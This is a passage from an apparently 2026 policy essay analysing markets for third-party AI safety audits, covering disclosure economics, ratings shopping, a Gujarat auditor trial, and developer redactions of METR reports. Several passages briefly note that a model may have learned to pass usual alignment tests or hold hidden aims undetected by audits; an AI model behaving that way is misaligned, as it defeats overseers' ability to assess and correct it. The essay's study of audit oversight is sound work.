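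| A wrong pass costs the auditor $1bn | $49.5m | $10m | $0.5m | $80m | 67% |
| Tests flag 1% of safe models | $60.3m | $1m | $11.3m | $8m | 16% |
| Tests flag 15% of safe models | $22.5m | $1m | Nothing | $8m | 63% |
| Outsiders charge for only half the harm | $11.3m | $1m | Nothing | $8m | 61% |
| The model has a 1% chance of being unsafe | Nothing | $0.1m | Nothing | $0.8m | None |

If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of safe models instead of 5%, a developer will buy even the tests that miss four in five unsafe models, because an undeserved bad report is less likely.

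If the auditor is liable for the full $1 billion after a wrong pass, its tests must catch two-thirds of unsafe models before it can offer an acceptable fee. If it has no liability, tests that catch only 20% of unsafe models can sell for up to $0.5 million, although customers learn very little from a pass. Protecting auditors from lawsuits could therefore restart the market, but with its least useful audits.

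In the last row, no audit sells even if the tests catch every unsafe model. Customers already think the model is probably safe, so they pay only $10 million less because of the risk. Removing that discount isn't worth a 5% chance of a false alarm that costs $200 million. Public confidence in AI could therefore stop audits from selling, just as distrust of auditors could.

The weakest assumption is probably that outsiders charge developers for risk at all. If they charged for less than about 37% of the harm they expected, nobody would buy even the 90% tests. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks can all turn AI risk into a financial cost. It says that AI service providers have resorted to offering unlimited indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses) to keep up sales. But it also says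 that firms caught up in enthusiasm for AI may underestimate the risk. And where insurers exclude AI from their policies, the developer pays no premium that an audit could reduce.

Customers also have to understand the report. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI companies that can each offer a reliable product or a cheaper, faster, less reliable one. A reliable company can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users know what it means. If too few do, both companies may choose the less reliable product, even when society would be better off with one reliable provider. Likewise, in the audit example, the developer won't buy the 90% tests if the customers who understand a pass account for less than about 37% of the $100 million charge.

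### Good tests that outsiders do not trust

When everyone knows the tests catch only 20% of unsafe models, the developer and auditor lose little by not trading, because the audit isn't worth much. They lose much more if relying parties think good tests are poor.

Suppose the developer and auditor know how many unsafe models the tests catch, and outsiders set their charges according to what they believe.

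| What the tests catch | What outsiders believe they catch | Developer pays up to | Auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $49.5m | $1m | Sale |
| 90% | 20% | Nothing | $1m | No sale |
| 20% | 20% | $0.5m | $8m | No sale |
| 20% | 90% | $69.7m | $8m | Sale |

In the second row, even a free audit would leave the developer $14.5 million worse off, because rigorous tests give it more bad reports and customers give it almost no credit for a pass. Tests that catch 90% of unsafe models sell only if outsiders believe they catch at least 38%. This is a true freeze, since both sides would accept any fee from $1 million to $49.5 million if outsiders knew how good the tests were.

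The last row supports the rival prediction that audits would still be sold but mean little. A developer would pay more for poor tests with a good reputation than for good tests, because it would get the same discount with fewer bad reports. Customers would then charge 1.2% of the harm for models with an 8.6% chance of being unsafe.

An audit can still be sold when both sides doubt the tests. If they think it equally likely that the tests catch 20% or 90% of unsafe models, they can use the average, 55%. At that rate, the developer will pay up to $25 million and the auditor needs $4.5 million. The sale fails if both sides prepare for the worst, as traders may do when they cannot put odds on a loss. The auditor then asks for $8 million and the developer offers $0.5 million. Auditors have had little feedback on catastrophic risks, so such caution is more likely there than in, say, software security.

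### When silence is bad news

So far, outsiders have treated an unaudited model as no riskier than average. Economists have good reasons to think they shouldn't.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie about the number, but can stay silent. A sensible buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Likewise, the buyer assumes that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number, even if it has no competitors.

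The same reasoning can work in stages. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, employers expect a student who doesn't to have about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing theirs, which lowers the expected average of the rest to 2.45, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling.

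Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and shows that it leads to full disclosure if communication is free and the buyer can tell when a seller is withholding information.

Developers may have private suspicions about their models, and in the example, who buys an audit depends on those suspicions. Suppose outsiders still think every model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the tests catch 90% of unsafe models. A developer that privately puts its model's risk at 1% would pay up to about $72 million for the audit. One that puts it at 30% would pay only about $0.5 million, less than any auditor would accept. The riskiest developers therefore don't buy audits, and outsiders who understand this should charge more for unaudited models.

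The best developers have the most to gain from taking part in the audit market, whereas in the used-car market the owners of the best cars are the first to leave.

Developers could even start buying poor tests if outsiders charged slightly more for unaudited models. With the 20% tests, the auditor needs $7.5 million more than the developer will pay. That gap would close if outsiders raised their charge for unaudited models from $100 million to $107.5 million, which they would do if they thought an unaudited model had a 10.75% chance of being unsafe instead of 10%.

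Outsiders may not penalise a developer for not publishing an audit while nobody buys them, because unaudited models are normal. Not publishing one would look suspicious if nearly every other developer had published a passing audit. A freeze could therefore last simply because it had already begun, and a market with many published audits would be harder to freeze.

Grossman also says that sellers who cannot prove their quality in advance can offer a warranty against something easy to observe later, such as a car breaking down. The indemnities that Tomei and colleagues mention work similarly for AI. If developers covered all the harm their models caused, customers would not need an audit to feel protected, though developers might still want one for themselves. But a warranty against a catastrophe gives customers little protection if the catastrophe would bankrupt the developer.

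### When nobody knows whether an audit took place

A developer can often claim ignorance, but the apple seller cannot, because buyers know that it has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. In Smith's account of Dye's work, investors sometimes cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. A manager with no news cannot prove that he has none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look closer to average.

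In the audit example, suppose developers can now commission audits in secret and withhold the bad reports. Every developer that passes publishes its report. The charge for a developer that publishes nothing then depends on outsiders' estimate of how many developers have been audited.

| Share of developers thought to have had an audit | Chance that a silent developer's model is unsafe | Charge for staying silent |
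|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $100m |
| 50% | 17% | $167m |
| 95% | 51% | $508m |
| 100% | 67% | $667m |

If outsiders think that 50% of developers have had an audit, a developer with a bad report loses $167 million by hiding it, well below the $300 million it would cost to repair or abandon the model. Developers that never had an audit lose the same $167 million, because outsiders can't tell them from developers hiding bad reports. Once outsiders think that more than about 80% of developers have had an audit, a developer with a bad report does better to repair the model than to stay silent.

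Secrecy also makes audits easier to sell. If a developer can freely hide a bad report, it will pay up to $13.5 million for the 20% tests, more than the $8 million the auditor needs. DeMarzo and colleagues similarly find that sellers will pay for tests that gain them nothing on average, if outsiders learn which test a seller took only when the seller reveals the result. A seller who skipped the test would lose the chance of a good result, and outsiders would still treat it like a seller hiding a bad one. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that sellers tend to choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass.

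Contracts can allow this kind of silence. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) cites research showing that companies' contracts with credit rating agencies let the companies hide both a rating and the fact that they bought one. AI audits also usually take place under confidential agreements, but there are few frontier developers, and some announce who tests their models. Outsiders will find it hard to ignore a missing report from one of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire an auditor.

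Those companies would still have a plausible excuse, because the promise sets no date for finishing the audit. Some audits also end without a conclusion for honest reasons, as when Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Each such case makes it a little easier for another developer to hide a bad result by claiming that its audit reached no conclusion. Milgrom's condition that buyers can detect withholding is therefore only partly met. It would be met more fully if auditors disclosed that they had started an audit and why they had stopped.

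### Why forcing disclosure can discourage testing

Governments could require developers to publish every audit report. In the example, this lowers the most a developer will pay for the 90% tests from $76.5 million to $49.5 million, and the audit still sells. For the 20% tests, the most a developer will pay falls from $13.5 million to $0.5 million, and the audit no longer sells. If customers trust every developer to obey the rule, they also stop suspecting that a developer with no report is hiding a bad one. They assume it had no audit and treat its model as average.

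Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, study the question for tests that cost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extend it to companies that must pay to learn how risky their products are. They find that a company investigates less when it has to publish what it learns, because it can no longer hide bad results. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, since mandatory disclosure gives customers all the information companies have but leads companies to gather less.

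An earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994), was more favourable to forced disclosure. Shavell found that sellers investigate too much when disclosure is voluntary, because some of what they learn helps them get a better price without making anything more valuable. By this reasoning, a fall in the number of audits after a disclosure rule might be an improvement. In the example, it would be good to lose the secret audits with the 20% tests, since developers would release the flagged models anyway.

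Bar-Gill and Porat point out that Shavell's result assumes sellers know no more than buyers before they investigate. They consider a homeowner who already suspects there is water under the house. If the law forces sellers to reveal the results of any survey, those with the strongest suspicions may avoid one so that buyers will confuse their houses with better ones. Sellers with few worries may pay for an unnecessary survey to set themselves apart. Under a disclosure rule for AI audits, careful developers could likewise buy most of the audits, while those with the most problems to fix buy none.

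Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds a related problem when a company and a regulator disagree about how safe a product should be. Suppose a drug is already on sale and the company would tolerate more risk than the regulator. If the regulator sees every test, the company may stop testing early, because a slightly worrying result could lead to a ban the company thinks is unjustified. If it can test in private, it keeps testing and withdraws the drug if the results are bad enough to alarm even the company. Private testing can leave both sides better off when the disagreement is large, but the regulator does better with public testing when it is small, since the company would have run the tests anyway.

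It is hard to say which case fits frontier AI. Developers test their models extensively in private, and some have held back models because of the results. But Herresthal's result depends on the company acting on very bad news, and a developer racing its competitors might set its safety standard too low for private testing to protect anyone.

Making developers pay for harm would reduce the conflict. Polinsky and Shavell show that if a company must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was, customers no longer care about the risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. In the audit example, a developer that has to pay the $1 billion itself can expect to lose $667 million by releasing a flagged model, whether or not anyone else sees the report. It would therefore spend $300 million to repair or abandon the model instead, and it would pay up to $49.5 million for the 90% tests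 under either rule. This works only if the developer can afford the damages and the cost of a bad report comes from repairs and delay, not from publicity.

### How closely this resembles 2008

The audit market most closely resembles the mortgage market of 2008 in that doubts about quality can push the lowest price sellers will accept above the highest price buyers will pay. The two markets differ mostly in what happens after the trade fails.

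A developer that cannot agree on a fee with an auditor can release its model unaudited and pay any charge for the risk. A bank stuck with mortgage securities still had to renew its short-term loans, so a failed sale could soon hurt both the bank and its creditors. When an audit falls through, by contrast, the developer may save money and the auditor loses only one contract. Most of the risk falls on people outside the negotiation, so neither side has much reason to try again. That would change if large customers refused to buy unaudited models.

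An audit also has no resale value, because it concerns one developer's model at one time. Bond buyers in 2007, by contrast, had to worry about what the next buyer would pay. If one developer negotiates a low audit fee, no other company has to mark down the audits it already has, so there is no direct counterpart to a fire-sale spiral. A patient investor also couldn't end an audit freeze by buying up cheap audits, the way Lone Star bought Merrill Lynch's CDOs.

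Distrust could still spread from one auditor to another, much as lenders' fear of subprime loans spread to unrelated bonds. If a model caused serious harm soon after an auditor had passed it, customers might decide that every auditor's tests were worse than they had thought. In the example, a rigorous auditor loses its buyers once outsiders believe its tests catch fewer than 38% of unsafe models, even if the tests are no worse than before.

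The small number of buyers makes an audit freeze both more likely and easier to end. Thousands of investors could buy mortgage bonds, so if one left, others remained. If two of six frontier developers stop buying audits, a third of the demand for the most advanced work disappears, and an auditor with one or two clients may close. But six companies can agree at a single meeting to start buying again, which thousands of bond investors could not do. Having so few buyers also makes a freeze harder to recognise, because one company's refusal might reflect a contract dispute rather than a market-wide problem.

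Finally, no lender forces anyone to buy or sell an audit. The fire sales of 2007 and 2008 did a lot of damage, but they also gave other owners some evidence of what buyers would pay. A developer and an auditor can disagree over price indefinitely without either running out of money as a result. The closest thing to a deadline for the audit is the model's launch date, and the developer can meet that date by launching without one.

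## Do companies avoid bad findings by refusing audits or by softening them?

A developer can avoid a bad report by launching without an audit. It can also get a report that is more favorable than the evidence justifies, perhaps by picking a lenient auditor or controlling what the auditor may publish. If most developers did the latter, the number of audits would hold steady or grow, but relying parties would learn less from each one. Something similar happened to credit ratings before 2008.

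### How banks got the ratings they wanted

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. By the 2000s, a bank assembling a CDO could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then pay only the ones whose ratings it liked. Investors seldom heard about the others. Economists call this ratings shopping, which means choosing the assessor expected to give the most favourable result.

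Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that shopping for ratings can inflate them even when every agency is honest. Suppose a bond is so hard to judge that each agency independently has an even chance of deciding it deserves AAA. A bank that asks one agency gets AAA half the time. If it asks three and publishes only the best rating, it gets AAA seven times out of eight. The bank gains more from shopping when the security is more complex. With a simple bond, the agencies would all agree and the bank would gain nothing by asking more than one.

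Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on investors taking a published rating at face value. Investors who knew that the bank had discarded two worse ratings would trust the published one less.

The same arithmetic applies to AI audits. In the earlier example, 10% of models are unsafe and good tests catch 90% of those. Suppose a developer secretly hires three auditors with tests this good, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes any pass it gets. An unsafe model now has a 27% chance of at least one pass instead of 10%, and a model with a published pass has about a 2.9% chance of being unsafe instead of 1.2%. Customers who thought there had been only one audit would charge the developer $11.6 million for an expected harm of about $29 million, even though all three auditors had done their work properly.

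A deep audit of a frontier model takes weeks or months of staff time, so few developers would commission three and publish only the most favorable. They are more likely to look for a favorable auditor before the work starts, by comparing auditors' reputations and the scopes they propose.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) considers rating agencies that are willing to lie. Suppose an agency earns $2 million for a favourable rating and nothing for an unfavourable one, because the bank then takes its business elsewhere. If investors catch the agency inflating a rating, it loses $10 million in future profits. Inflating pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Few bonds default in a boom, so investors catch fewer lies, and Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings then. They also find that competition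 between agencies can make the market work less well, because the bank can go to another agency.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang checked the records of 916 CDOs for inflated ratings. A leading agency used a model to calculate how much of each CDO could be rated AAA, but its analysts could depart from the result and often did so in the bank's favour. The CDOs that came out worst in the model tended to get the biggest increases in AAA share, and Griffin and Tang could not explain the increases by the factors that might have justified them.

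The CDOs with large increases later suffered more severe downgrades than the rest. That should not have happened if the increases mainly reflected things the analysts knew and the model left out, as an agency could argue. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs rated AAA met only the agency's own default standard for AA. We can't tell from the records what the analysts were thinking, and some of them may have shared the general optimism about house prices, but honest mistakes should not have helped the weakest deals most.

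In later work with Jordan Nickerson, *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin and Tang compared AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P with tranches rated by only one of them. The tranches with two ratings defaulted more often, although two top ratings should have been a better sign than one if banks had merely been shopping among honest agencies. The agencies also departed further from their models when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Much of the softening therefore seems to have happened inside the agencies, as each tried to match the other.

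Inflated ratings helped keep CDOs selling until July 2007, when mass downgrades showed investors that the ratings were unreliable. Trading largely stopped within weeks. Softening audit findings can therefore be an early stage of a freeze as well as an alternative to one.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

We cannot tell from the history of credit ratings how much of the leniency came from banks paying for the ratings, because no comparable group of agencies was paid by someone else. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) created such a comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required many industrial plants to have a pollution audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

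The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

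Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers' own readings showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants the researchers compared, about 29% of readings under the usual system wrongly showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut these false passes by 80%, to roughly 6% of readings.

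Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the usual system, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so it is hard to blame the false readings on incompetence.

Before the trial, Gujarat fit the rival prediction, since auditors sold reports every year and many of the reports were worthless. But the plants could not lawfully refuse an audit, so the trial cannot show whether they would have preferred to refuse. It also cannot show how much each change contributed, since random assignment without rechecking might have done much less.

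Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company has proposed rules that would require the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers would prevent "evaluator shopping".

The trial would be harder to repeat with AI audits than with audits of chimney smoke. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job, and very few can audit a frontier model. An engineer can recheck a smoke reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, and an AI auditor's test results can be rechecked in much the same way. But no instrument measures whether a model would betray its developer, and a lenient judgment on that question is hard to expose when nobody agrees on what a strict one would be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about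 risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is further along than the science. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the usual tests of alignment.

### What a developer can strike out

The contracts between AI developers and assessors offer more direct evidence, especially METR's, because METR publishes an unusual amount about its terms. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It later asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

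By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it could publish a report, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it first. Both sides understood informally that the teams would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or their tone. But it also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

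For GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, METR said that a review removed some of the detail of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato, replying for METR to a reader's question, wrote that none of these cuts affected the conclusions.

These statements are reassuring, but an assessor who knows that the developer could block a harsh sentence may never write it, even if the developer never uses that power. This is less likely in METR's case, because an organisation that wanted to please OpenAI would probably not have disclosed that the contract gave the company a veto.

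The terms have been improving unevenly. For METR's pilot risk report on four companies, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control over the text. Anthropic still had a complete veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing. After it commented, METR made small changes to the wording and method but kept the same conclusions.

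In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said the company's own reports were not enough, even at hundreds of pages, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singled out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

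Under the proposal, evaluators may publish their findings. Anthropic may redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Press reports in October therefore gave opposite impressions of the arrangement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company would be unable to silence the six METR staff now working in its offices, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that it could still require redactions. Both are right, because Anthropic has given up its veto over the conclusions but can still remove some of the evidence for them.

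Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Both also worry that evaluators who work in a developer's office and are invited to Friday drinks may find it awkward to criticise the staff they befriend. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

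The ban on hiding unfavourable findings is also hard to apply because a finding can be both unfavourable and proprietary. For example, Anthropic said its redactions in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Evidence that AI is greatly accelerating a company's research would interest competitors and alarm the public for the same reason, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular cut was made to protect confidential information or to hide an unfavourable finding.

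### Did the redactions soften the verdict?

In this case the redactions left the main conclusions intact. METR could freely share its highest-level judgments about risk. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

One of the surviving judgments was unwelcome. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

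METR also exposed some softening by the developer. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", although an auditor checking only for accuracy would have passed the public wording.

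The redactions still did some harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the report found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic had removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. A reader who doubts the conclusion cannot check the analysis for mistakes and has to decide whether to trust METR.

METR is also the assessor least likely to soften a report, because it takes no fees from AI companies and its influence depends heavily on its reputation for independence. Its conduct shows that an auditor can work closely with a developer and still publish an awkward finding, but it is much weaker evidence about how a firm would behave if it needed the developer's next contract to pay its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) recognises this problem in principle by saying that evaluators should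 not hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic also lists Accenture, a large commercial consulting firm, among its evaluators, and there is no public record yet for comparing the two kinds of assessor.

### Findings that nobody has to answer

A developer has no need to refuse an audit or soften one if it can ignore the result at little cost. Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, tried to measure how often companies respond. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and counted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They then narrowed these down:

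| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. By that test, companies responded to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. Casper and colleagues could document that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

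The test misses any repair that a company makes quietly. A developer might strengthen a safeguard without announcing it, perhaps to avoid showing attackers where the old one was weak. It might fix a fault in its next model through general improvements in training, so no single change corresponds to the finding. It might have found the problem before the outside report appeared and see no reason to credit anyone. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%.

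*Unmitigated?* (2026), another study of corporate disclosure, had the same difficulty. Its researchers used public documents and wrote to 178 companies to invite corrections, but still thought they had probably underestimated what companies do in private. They add that a company may acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it. Likewise, some of the 25 public responses that Casper and colleagues counted may not have worked.

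The 154 findings are therefore poor evidence that companies left 154 dangers in place, but they do suggest that outsiders can seldom see whether a finding made any difference. Customers who can't see whether a developer fixed a flaw have little reason to pay more for an audited model.

The study also provides no direct evidence about whether companies soften findings. Many of the reports came from researchers whom no developer had hired, and the count could not include any finding that a developer kept out of a report.

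### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn much from employees, so a company can also soften an audit by making its staff afraid to talk. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the suspicion that this had happened there, but did not settle it. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

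The three researchers reject this account. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that they accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

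The two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job includes dealing with an evaluator could still pass on something the company had not cleared, and a company could enforce a genuine rule more severely because the disclosure embarrassed it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

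Whoever is right, engineers who have read about the dismissals may answer questions more briefly in later audits, or ask a lawyer first. An auditor would find it hard to notice what they left out. A written rule that staff may give a named auditor any information the audit covers would reduce this problem. It would also make it easier for the company to prove a real breach.

### Does competition make auditors lenient?

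In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that competition among government-licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would push them towards leniency. In most proposals, the developer picks the IVO and pays it. An IVO that wants repeat business then has a reason to grade gently, and a developer that shops around will find one that does. Weil explicitly compares IVOs with the rating agencies. Lawmakers and scholars who want private bodies to audit AI often see competition as an advantage, because it should push auditors to improve their methods faster than a government agency could.

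Weil thinks the danger grows if a passing grade also protects the developer from lawsuits, as a failed California bill would have allowed. A developer that fears being sued has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, while a protected developer needs to do only what earns the passing grade.

Weil reports that supporters of IVOs expect the government to license them and revoke the licence of any that grades too easily. They also expect an IVO to want to protect its reputation. Weil replies that a public body able to second-guess technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful firms would need the expertise that governments are said to lack. If governments had that expertise, they would have much less need for IVOs.

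This reply goes too far. Checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer people than doing all of it, and in Gujarat, rechecking one reading in five was part of a package of changes that removed most of the false passes. A regulator with a modest technical staff could rerun some of an IVO's tests and compare the results, but it could not check in this way an IVO's judgment that the risk of a catastrophe is acceptably low. Licensing should therefore work better against careless reports on security controls than against overly favorable opinions on whether a model has hidden aims.

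Reputation has the same weakness. In the invented example above, an agency gained by inflating a rating if the chance of getting caught was below 20%. If a lenient judgment about catastrophic risk has only a 1% chance of being discovered, the auditor gains by being lenient unless getting caught would cost it more than 100 times its fee. Moody's and S&P inflated ratings even though they had decades of reputation to protect.

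Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of electrical goods although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil answers that the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they insist on a mark that means something. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and the developer's customers may not care enough on their behalf. (Weil would prefer insurers to do the verifying, since they would have to pay for their own mistakes.)

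Weil's strongest argument is the one about customers. It is weaker when the customer would also be a victim, such as a bank whose licensed AI agent leaks its account data. That customer might well pay for a rigorous audit of the risks to itself, but perhaps not of the risks to everyone else. Competition could then produce strict audits of ordinary faults and lenient audits of catastrophic risk.

Auditors may also face less pressure to be lenient now than they will later, because specialists are still scarce and an auditor with a queue of clients can risk losing one. As more firms enter the market, each will have more to fear from displeasing a developer. Training more auditors would ease the shortage, but without some control over who chooses the auditor, it could also help developers shop for a lenient one.

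### Signs that would tell refusal from softening

A high share of favourable reports would fit either explanation. If developers with bad models refuse audits, the reports that remain will be mostly favourable and mostly correct. If auditors are softening their conclusions, the reports will be just as favourable and often wrong. An outsider has to look at other evidence:

| Evidence | If developers refuse | If auditors soften |
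|---|---|---|
| Number of audits | Falls, or more audits start and never finish | Holds steady or grows |
| What a developer does after a bad report | Stops buying audits | Moves to another auditor, or buys a narrower audit |
| Which auditors lose work | Nearly all | Mainly the strict ones |
| Results near a danger threshold | Few reports above it | An unusual number just below it |
| Independent checks of favourable reports | Mostly confirm them | Often contradict them |

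Independent checks are the most informative, and Duflo and colleagues used them to discover what was wrong in Gujarat. The other rows are easier to misread. A developer may change auditors because the old one was slow, and a model may be just below a threshold because its developer stopped training there on purpose. With so few developers, two or three such cases could look like a pattern.

Outsiders would also need to know about audits that developers abandoned and changes to an audit's scope after it began. Current contracts usually keep both confidential, so counting published reports would miss most refusals and could not reveal softening.

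Refusal and softening can also be hard to separate because an auditor who expects a developer to walk away after a harsh report may write a mild one, and outsiders would then never see a refusal. A good way to detect this would be to have two auditors examine the same model with the same access, with only one depending on the developer for its next contract. If the dependent auditor were regularly milder, the threat of refusal would be a likely reason, even if no developer had ever turned an auditor away.

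## Have markets for expert safety or credit opinions frozen before?

Before 2008, the credit rating agencies kept clients by giving generous ratings. In July 2010 they refused to let bond issuers quote their ratings in official documents, and part of the American bond market stopped. The market for fire-safety certificates for English flats froze in a similar way after 2018. Europe's system for certifying medical devices fell far behind, and insurers have been excluding AI from their policies since 2025, but neither looks like a true freeze.

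### The rating agencies refuse to sign

A company that sells securities to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Accountants, engineers and other experts quoted in it must consent in writing, which makes them liable for what they said. If investors sue over a false statement, the expert has to show that it took due care. For 28 years the SEC exempted the main rating agencies from this liability. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, ended the exemption on 22 July 2010.

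Four agencies said between 15 and 23 July that they would not consent (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*, 2011). One of them, Fitch, explained that ratings are based on predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies*, 2010).

The refusal mattered because the SEC's Regulation AB required issuers of asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans) to disclose in the prospectus any rating on which the sale depended. Issuers now needed the agency's consent to include the rating, but leaving it out would break the rule.

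Ford's lending arm had to postpone a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by car loans. Issuers offered no new asset-backed bonds that week, after offering $3 billion the week before, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The City Square's *Bond market at standstill because of Dodd-Frank bill* (2010). The radio programme Marketplace (2010) described a $1.4 trillion market as essentially shut, but added that there had been little activity beforehand.

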